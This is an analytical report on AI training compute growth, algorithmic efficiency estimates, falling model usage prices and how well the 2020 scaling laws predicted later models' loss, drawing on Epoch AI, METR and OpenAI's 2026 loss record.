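The growth in training compute after 2018 had three main sources, which Epoch AI measured separately for the ten largest models at each date. Because the three growth rates multiply, it compared their logarithms to calculate each source's share of the growth.

| Source of growth since 2018 | Growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of total growth |
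|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold (1.50 to 1.91) | about 40% |
| Length of training | 1.53-fold (1.37 to 1.71) | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold (1.36 to 1.48) | about 27% |

Multiplied together, these give 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because different models are missing different data. Developers may also have kept their chips busier. Chip utilisation rose by about 10 per cent a year among the 22 models with figures, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was too small.

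Faster chips accounted for only about a quarter of the growth, with speed doubling every two years, the same rate as Moore's law. The rest came from buying or renting more chips and running them for longer. To keep up 11.5-fold annual growth with the same gains in chip speed and training time, developers would have had to use more than five times as many chips each year.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and better methods. Suppose these improvements make a month of training g times more productive each year, and the developer has to finish by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives more months of training but makes each month less productive. The best length is 1/ln(g) years. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms improve threefold and hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. That makes g about 4.05,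 so the longest worthwhile run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects training time to reach the limit in about May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The later part of that range may be more realistic. LessWrong commenter gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that outside estimates of the length of the biggest runs are usually three to four months. If the biggest runs take four months in late 2026 and lengthen 1.4-fold a year, they would not reach the limit until early 2029.

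### GPT-5 and the move away from pretraining

Between 2024 and 2026, some leading companies stopped putting most of their additional compute into larger pretraining runs. The clearest case is GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before. Continuing that pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, Transformer reported.

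Epoch AI attributes the slowdown to better returns from post-training, the later stages of training that include reinforcement learning. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made extra post-training much more valuable. With them, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could cut pretraining compute by a factor of ten and get the same performance.

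That does not explain why OpenAI did not apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5, or give a smaller model enough post-training to reach GPT-4.5's total training compute. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI lacked the time. Larger models make each post-training experiment slower and more expensive, and good training data take time to produce. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

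OpenAI's total compute use was still growing. Its spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run took less. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

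In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the shift would be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. Starting at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute in eight months, and any further increase would then require more total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

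Later evidence points that way, although it is indirect. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, identifies Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, as probably the first models that were much larger than GPT-4 and trained with up-to-date methods. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own pretraining results in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that.

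A faster fall in loss could come from more compute, better methods or both. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of research, and then used its spare compute for several larger runs. If gw is right, OpenAI had built up a new compute overhang like the one Epoch AI suspects existed before 2018.

### Single runs and the world's stock of chips

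Companies had that spare compute because they kept buying chips while their best models used only modestly more training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. In 2025 the company used roughly half of its compute for research and training and half for running its products.

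Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

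| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5-fold | since 2020 |
| Computing power of the largest single data centre | 3.3-fold | since August 2024 |
| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3-fold | since 2022 |
| Computing power added each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |

The second row comes from a record that Epoch AI found was doubling every seven months, and the third from Epoch AI's data on chip production. The largest runs have therefore grown faster than the total stock of chips, but they still use little of it. If the 15 million H100 equivalents mentioned above ran at a third of their rated speed, they could do all the operations in Grok 4's training in little more than a day. A single run is therefore limited by how many chips a developer can afford to commit to it and how many can work together, rather than by a worldwide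 shortage of chips.

Longer training accounts for most of the gap between the first two rows. The largest data centre grew 3.3-fold a year and training time grew 1.4-fold, which multiply to about 4.6-fold a year. Once runs stop getting longer, their compute can grow only about as fast as the largest data centre, unless developers spread each run over several data centres or build them faster.

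## Did algorithmic efficiency keep doubling every 16 months?

Developers who cannot get more chips can still find methods that reach the same result with less training compute. Hernandez and Brown estimated that this efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. Nearly every later estimate is higher, usually threefold a year or more, so progress was probably faster than they measured. But the uncertainty is very large, and experiments published in late 2025 cast doubt on whether there is a single rate to measure.

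### Retraining networks to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as a fixed target for later networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the correct label for 79.1 per cent of test images.

They trained open-source versions of well-known later networks from scratch and counted how many passes through the photographs each one needed to match AlexNet. They calculated compute much as OpenAI had in its 2018 analysis. AlexNet had trained for 90 passes. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, matched it after 4, and each pass took half as much computation. Together these savings account for the 44-fold reduction.

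| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11-fold | none (2.6 times more) | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2-fold | 1.35-fold | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5-fold | 5.5-fold | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22-fold | 2-fold | 44-fold |

The result depends on some small choices about training. AlexNet had come within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, and the doubling time would have been less than two months longer. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, could matter more. On the usual schedule, many networks reached the target at exactly pass 31, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed out the drop, which often raised the measured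 efficiency by a factor of two to four. Lowering the last measurement in the series by a factor of four would lengthen the doubling time from 16 months to about two years, the pace of Moore's law.

They also looked at a few other tasks, and most of them showed much faster progress.

| Task | Period | Reduction in compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, at the level of ResNet-50 (a 2015 network) | 4 years | 10-fold | 17 months |
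| English–French translation | 3 years | 61-fold | 6 months |
| Go | 1 year | 8-fold | 4 months |
| The video game Dota 2 | 2 months | 5-fold | 25 days |

Hernandez and Brown cautioned that the Go and Dota figures covered short periods and mostly reflected single research groups improving their own systems. The translation result, which compares a 2014 system with the Transformer, is harder to dismiss. It was an early sign that algorithmic efficiency in language might be doubling faster than every 16 months.

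In "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks", Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had few data points, all from tasks that had attracted heavy investment and seen obvious progress, and they did not know how well the trend would generalize to other tasks. They counted only the final training run, leaving out the compute used to find a good design. Their method also could not measure AlexNet's own gain over earlier systems, which might have needed vastly more compute to match its performance. They suggested, for comparison, that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's Atari player, to match AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They therefore thought their estimate of a 44-fold efficiency gain might be a serious underestimate.

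Such a trend had some precedent for lasting. Software for a class of optimisation problems had doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, with hardware held fixed. But Hernandez and Brown pointed out that the head of a company that sold such software had designed the test behind this figure.

### Why a low target understates progress

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, studied ImageNet with a different method. They collected published results for more than a hundred networks and fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from training compute, training data and year of publication, using the year as a proxy for better methods. In their fit, a year of new methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 2.8, which means that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months. When they refitted the equation to random resamples of the data,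 the doubling time averaged 8.95 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months.

That interval contains 16 months, so the two studies do not strictly conflict. Erdil and Besiroglu still expected the earlier method to give a slower rate, mainly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. An old design can reach it with modest extra compute, so a new design can save only a little. At higher accuracies, an old design improves more and more slowly as it grows and may never reach the target, so the measured saving from a new design can be enormous.

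They illustrated this with their own equation, this time scoring only a network's best guess. On that measure AlexNet gets about 63 per cent of images right. The compute needed to reach 60 per cent halved every 7.7 months, compared with every 6.7 months for 80 per cent and every 0.67 months for 88 per cent, which was close to the best results at the time.

But the accuracy target seems to explain only part of the gap. Near AlexNet's accuracy, the equation still gives a doubling time of less than eight months, about half of what Hernandez and Brown measured there. The target makes a large difference only near the highest accuracy that networks could then reach, and Hernandez and Brown found almost the same rate at the harder ResNet-50 level.

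Erdil and Besiroglu also suggested that retraining old networks with modern software hides some of the progress. This seems a weaker explanation, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, whereas a faster software library changes how quickly a chip performs them. Network size may matter more, because researchers built the later networks for high accuracy, which made some of them larger than they needed to be to match AlexNet's accuracy. Just shrinking ResNet-50 made it 2.1 times more efficient at reaching that target.

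### Faster estimates for language models

The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues fitted scaling laws with an added time trend to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two widely used text datasets. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. According to Epoch AI's summary of the same research, the Transformer accounted for almost two years' worth of that progress. Increases in compute and data still accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the total improvement in performance.

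That interval appears to rule out a 16-month doubling time for language, but it widened when recalculated with updated data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by Anson Ho in February 2026, gives the new range as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The lower end is slower than the rate from 2020. Ho also accepted a criticism from the researcher Parker Whitfill that the 2024 model wrongly assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower, or possibly faster.

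Newer studies mostly use test scores instead of loss, so they capture some of the gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates capability from benchmark results and tracks how much training compute models need to reach a given level. According to Epoch AI, the paper's main method gives a sixfold reduction a year, and a direct search for newer models that match older ones with less compute gives about tenfold. Another 2025 estimate, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, is threefold a year.

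The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimates. It fits a trend to models released from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model. On that trend, the required compute falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

Fitted lines like these often rest on a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth as much compute. If that gain recurred every month, efficiency would grow about 240 million-fold (5^12) a year. Epoch AI treats such cases as outliers, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single fitted line.

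| Year of estimate | What it covers | Gain per year (interval) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold (none given) | 16 months |
| 2022 | Image recognition | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 10) | 9 months |
| 2024 | Language models, pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3, later 1.5 to 64) | 8 months |
| 2025 | Language models, mostly pretraining | 3-fold (2 to 40) | 7.6 months |
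| 2025 | Benchmark scores, main method | 6-fold (2 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| 2025 | Models matching earlier ones, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |
| 2026 | Ho's best guess for all training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3.6 months |

The last interval is an 80 per cent interval, and the range for the sixfold estimate covers different model families. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2018 compute analysis, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Even a threefold annual gain would let a developer match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP four years later with about 10^23, which weakens any legal threshold fixed in FLOP.

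Some of this progress came from better training data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI observes that their designs do not look different enough to account for that. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate much of it with other models. They also use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the larger model's training compute.

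Training compute figures for a distilled model normally leave out the compute used to train the larger model it learns from, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. Because it works only once someone has trained the larger model, the highest estimates of efficiency gains are a good guide to how quickly others can catch up with a leading model, but a poor guide to how quickly the leader can move ahead.

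### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption and looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold total gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

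They began with a small modern Transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions, measuring how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Including published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold. The figure they were trying to explain was nearly 300 times larger.

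They found that scale explained this. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language network, at a range of small sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew as the runs got larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. In contrast, Transformers with and without the improvements made after 2017 improved with scale at almost the same rate, so those later changes seemed to reduce the compute needed by a roughly constant factor.

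Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, gave the following gains:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7-fold from the 2022 change in how developers divided compute between model size and data
- 2.6-fold from everything else

The product is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two items, whose value depends on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the same curves suggest a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, which is less than a decade of Moore's law would give.

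A developer can therefore appear to make steady algorithmic progress just by using more compute. Suppose a company trains the same kind of Transformer every year on a growing compute budget, and always includes a feature that halves the compute required. The company could correctly report that its efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, even though it has invented nothing new. It could also correctly report no progress compared with a Transformer without the feature, because its model is always exactly twice as efficient.

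The 16-month figure comes from small training runs. Matching AlexNet takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP with the original network and roughly 10^16 with EfficientNet-b0, both tiny amounts by current standards. If efficiency gains depend on scale in image networks as they do in language models, a measurement at that scale would be expected to show slow progress. The 2020 estimate of the doubling time could then be about right for small training runs and far too long for large ones.

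The main result's weak point is that it extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude from LSTM runs that, Epoch AI notes, used less than 10^17 FLOP. Small changes in the fitted slopes can change the total a lot. An earlier version of the paper estimated a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP, while the revised version estimates 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the LSTMs, that they ran no experiments on data quality, and that many developers may not have followed the older recipe for dividing compute. Models also improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more naturally than scale does.

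There is nevertheless fairly strong evidence that some gains depend on scale, because the gap between Transformers and LSTMs widened within the range tested. It is far less certain how much of the past decade's progress these gains account for. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes scale-dependent algorithms as only weak evidence against using past progress to predict future progress.

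### Two ways to calculate one year's gain

Whether past efficiency gains came partly from larger training runs matters most for forecasts in which methods improve while compute stays nearly constant. One such forecast is the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their own methods without many more chips. If larger runs did contribute, past gains overstate how fast methods would improve in that scenario.

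Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that the bias exists but argues that it is probably small. He explains why with a hypothetical example in which a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model, using newer methods, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The company could start from the finished 2026 model and work out how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match it. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, then:

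10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3-fold gain

This includes any extra benefit that the new methods get from the larger budget. To remove it, the company could work out how well the 2026 methods would perform with only the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP, and how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match that. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, then:

(2.5 × 10^25) ÷ 10^25 = 2.5-fold gain

The second calculation is the right one for a world with fixed compute. The two answers are close because compute only tripled between the models. Davidson thinks companies probably compare their methods every few months, which would leave even less time for growing compute to inflate the result. He says the bias could be severe if a method were measured after compute had grown 1,000-fold since its discovery.

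His reply is persuasive for companies' internal estimates if they measure progress that way, but he is guessing that they do, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it. His argument gives much less support to estimates that compare 2023 models with 2012 models, because compute grew enormously in between.

### The falling price of using a model

The estimates above concern training. The price of using a trained model has fallen faster than most of them would suggest. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than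 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics. They fell faster when a level of performance was new, at a rate of 75-fold a year when a score first became possible and 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) dates the 13-fold trend from 2023, and rougher evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021.

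Prices can fall without better training methods, because chips get cheaper, companies cut their margins or accept losses, or developers spend more on training a small model so that it costs less to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of price declines that ranged from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the decline was about threefold a year when the 2025 paper included only openly available models, to limit the effect of competition, and removed the fall in hardware prices. That is close to Ho and colleagues' rate for training, but the two rates measure different things, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

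Hernandez and Brown also looked briefly at the computation needed to run image-recognition networks and found that it halved about every 15 months, almost the same as for training. In its blog post on their work, OpenAI suggested that policymakers could use efficiency trends to develop accurate intuitions about what AI would cost to deploy. Combined with Moore's law, the 15-month trend implied that the price of a given ability would fall about 2.5-fold a year, far slower than the 13-fold annual fall since 2023.

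### Effective compute

The trends published by 2020 overestimated growth in compute and underestimated growth in efficiency. These errors partly offset each other in effective compute, which combines the two. OpenAI compared effective compute to money adjusted for inflation, because the same number of operations achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. The published trends implied that effective compute would grow about 19-fold a year (11.5 × 1.7). Later estimates of 4.2-fold annual growth for compute and about threefold for efficiency imply about 13-fold.

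Over seven and a half years, roughly from the 2018 compute analysis to the end of 2025, the differences between the old and new rates compound as follows:

Compute alone: (11.5 ÷ 4.2)^7.5 ≈ 1,900

Effective compute: (19.3 ÷ 12.6)^7.5 ≈ 25

A forecast of compute alone would have been about 1,900 times too high, while a forecast of effective compute would have been only about 25 times too high. These figures compare only growth rates from a shared starting point, so they do not match the errors for actual models such as Grok 4. The efficiency figures also come from different tasks, images in 2020 and text in 2024.

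The result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. The table below holds compute growth at 4.2-fold a year and varies only the gain from better methods.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Error in the 2020 projection after 7.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (the 2020 figure) | 7-fold | 1,900 times too high |
| 2.1-fold (from the scaling experiments) | 9-fold | 360 times too high |
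| 3-fold (from language models) | 13-fold | 25 times too high |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess, with post-training) | 42-fold | 340 times too low |

The two errors would have cancelled if efficiency had grown 4.6-fold a year. That rate is well within the range of published estimates, so it is unclear whether the 2020 projection of effective compute was too high or too low. The last row probably overstates growth at the frontier, because some of the measured gain comes from distilling existing models.

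Multiplying the two rates also treats them as independent. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, slower growth in compute would have reduced the measured gain from better methods.

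## Did the 2020 scaling laws predict the loss of later models?

The 2020 scaling laws predicted a model's loss well when developers made the model larger but changed little else about its training. GPT-3's loss was close to the predicted curve, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from training runs at least 10,000 times smaller. But the laws don't predict when loss will fall. OpenAI's own record, published in November 2026, shows that loss barely improved for almost three years and then fell steeply.

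### The formulas

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers on up to 23 billion tokens of text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They fitted three formulas for the loss, L:

- L = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L = (5.4 × 10^13 ÷ D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- L = (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ C)^0.050, where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days

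Each formula applies when its quantity is the only one in short supply. The compute formula also assumes that the developer splits the budget optimally between model size and data. DeepMind later showed that the split Kaplan and colleagues recommended was not optimal.

Formulas of this kind are called power laws, and they make a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The exponent sets how steep the line is. These exponents are small, so even large increases in compute, parameters or data lower the loss only modestly. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.050, or 0.89, which is the 11 per cent reduction mentioned earlier. Ten times the parameters lowers it by 16 per cent, and ten times the data by 20 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

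| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss from the compute formula | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 0.20 |

The fits covered eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in model size and just over two in data. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the parameters that store the vocabulary. Within that range, the network's design had little effect on loss. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss on books, Wikipedia and other text outside the training data fell in parallel with loss on the Reddit pages. A forecaster could therefore consider only a future model's size and ignore most other details.

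The exponent for compute was uncertain, with estimates ranging from 0.050 to 0.057. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.057 directly, but they had trained most of their models with the same number of examples per step, which wasted some compute. Correcting for this gave 0.050, which they recommended for extrapolation. Their other fits implied 0.054. The difference between these values barely affects the predicted loss over a tenfold increase in compute, but over a 100,000-fold increase, an exponent of 0.057 gives a loss about 8 per cent lower than 0.050 does.

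### Where the laws had to fail

A straight line on such a graph eventually reaches a loss lower than any model could achieve, because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues found that their formulas would contradict each other before the line reached that point.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended using most extra compute to train larger models. With ten times more compute, the model would be about five times larger but would train on only about twice as much data. If data grow that slowly, the data formula lets the loss fall with compute at an exponent of only about 0.03 (0.095 multiplied by 0.26, the exponent for data growth with compute, and rounded up). The compute formula's loss starts higher but falls faster, with an exponent of 0.050, so the two curves must cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute formula gives a lower loss than the data formula allows.

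The two lines cross at the breakdown point described earlier, about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. At that point, a model would have trained on a trillion tokens and reached a loss of 1.7. The rounded constants printed in the paper put the crossing at about 100,000 petaflop/s-days, the top of that range. Rounding matters this much because the lines are nearly parallel, so a slight change in either slope moves the crossing a long way.

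Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in ordinary text. A loss of about 1.7 would then be what remains because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next, and the curve would flatten at or before 1.7.

Later in 2020, an overlapping group at OpenAI added that flattening to the formula. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained Transformers on images, video, mathematical problems and paired pictures and text. They fitted the loss with an extra constant:

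L = L∞ + (C₀ ÷ C)^α

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. Only the rest of the loss follows a power law. If the total loss is 2.0 and L∞ is 1.0, an increase in compute that cuts the reducible part by 11 per cent lowers the total by only 5.5 per cent, to 1.89. The total loss therefore follows a curve on a log-log graph, and subtracting L∞ gives a straight line.

The extra constant matters most for long extrapolations, because its effect grows as the loss approaches it. It is also hard to estimate from models whose loss is still far above it. Henighan and colleagues could estimate it for images, but not for language, even with data from the largest language models of the time.

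### GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3, released four months after the paper by Kaplan and colleagues, was the first large test of its scaling laws. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in their fits, and training it took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations.

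"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" fitted a new formula to the GPT-3 family, L = 2.57 × C^-0.048, where L is loss and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. At GPT-3's compute, it gives a loss of about 1.73, while the earlier formula from "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives 1.76. The comparison is loose because the two groups of models were trained on different mixtures of text, but a gap of less than 2 per cent is small for such a long extrapolation.

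OpenAI ran a stricter test with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast the model's final loss on code from its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods, each using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law plus an irreducible loss to their losses. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from the run. The final loss was very close to the fitted curve.

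Based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, the largest of the smaller runs used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what was used to train GPT-3. Before spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run, a company could therefore check, for a tiny fraction of that amount, whether the run was likely to work.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss supports the general form of the scaling law, but not the 2020 constants, because OpenAI fitted new constants for its own methods and code. It published a graph of the forecast but did not disclose GPT-4's compute, parameter count or amount of training data, so outsiders cannot place the model on the original curve. Companies are also more likely to publish forecasts that succeeded than ones that failed, so the result shows that such forecasts can be accurate, but not how often they are.

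### Past the predicted breakdown

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used about 240,000 petaflop/s-days, 24 times the central estimate for where the two formulas cross and more than twice the upper end of the range. There was no visible breakdown there, partly because the conflict between the formulas was small at first and partly because it depended on how developers chose to use their compute.

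At GPT-4's compute, the 2020 compute formula gives a loss of 1.43. A run that followed the 2020 recipe would have used about a trillion tokens, for which the data formula gives a loss of at least 1.46, so the two formulas conflict by only about 2 per cent. Under DeepMind's later rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a smaller model on about 8 trillion tokens. The data formula then allows a loss as low as 1.19, and the conflict disappears.

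The crossing resulted from the recommendation to add data slowly, and it moved further away once developers stopped doing so. Kaplan and colleagues were right that their equations could not all hold past that point. Their suggestion that language models would reach their best possible performance there now looks wrong, although their predicted loss of 1.7 is harder to judge. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated an irreducible loss of 1.69, but they used different text, tokenized differently, so the match may be a coincidence.

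### OpenAI's loss record

For most of the period after GPT-4, leading companies published little about the loss of their best models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the loss records of 13 OpenAI models, beginning with GPT-3.5. He accepted that this would help competitors, and argued that companies should adopt loss as a common measure and base safety limits on it.

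OpenAI measured the loss, also called log-perplexity, of every base model (the model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning) on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of these losses. The last column below converts each one into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

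| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A 2026 model that produced major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

These losses are far below the 2020 paper's 1.7 mainly because code is more repetitive than ordinary writing, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly.

Cotra and Denain work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They got the two rates given earlier by fitting two straight lines to the record, with a break in February 2026, and left out an unreleased OpenAI model. The second rate, 0.156 a year, is seven times the first. METR has since widened that estimate to between four and ten times, depending on the fitting method, according to an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och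 kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Even the slow early rate may overstate progress in the years after GPT-4. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line gives for all of 2022 to 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, the large model of early 2025, which scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3.

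### Why a slowdown would have been normal

METR notes that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This is because a power law gives diminishing returns, even when compute grows by the same factor every year.

If compute grows fivefold a year and the exponent is 0.050, the loss shrinks by 7.7 per cent a year. Starting from GPT-4's 0.91, it would fall by 0.070 in the first year, 0.065 in the second and 0.060 in the third. With an irreducible loss and the same exponent, the yearly falls would be smaller, since only part of the 0.91 could shrink. The real exponent for OpenAI's code is unknown, so these figures are only a guide, but the falls get smaller each year with any exponent.

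Before 2026, the loss in OpenAI's record fell more slowly than in the example, and afterwards it fell more than twice as fast as in the example. If a law of this kind held throughout, the growth of compute or the improvement of methods must have sped up sharply.

The total improvement since GPT-4 is less surprising than its timing. With an exponent of 0.050 and no irreducible loss, going from 0.91 to 0.76 requires this much more effective compute:

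(0.91 ÷ 0.76)^20 ≈ 37-fold

Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2026 at about 60 times GPT-4's compute. Better methods could also have supplied the whole increase, because a threefold gain each year comes to 47-fold over three and a half years. By this rough standard, OpenAI could have reached 0.76 between 2023 and 2026 without any extraordinary advance. The loss's long plateau near 0.9 and its later drop within a few months still need explaining.

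### More compute, better methods or a faulty measurement?

The simplest explanation is gw's, described earlier, that OpenAI put off larger pretraining runs and then caught up. gw calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. gw guesses that five or six months separated the March 2026 model, known as Spud, from the model behind OpenAI's mathematical results. That was long enough for at least one more large training run, and perhaps several overlapping ones.

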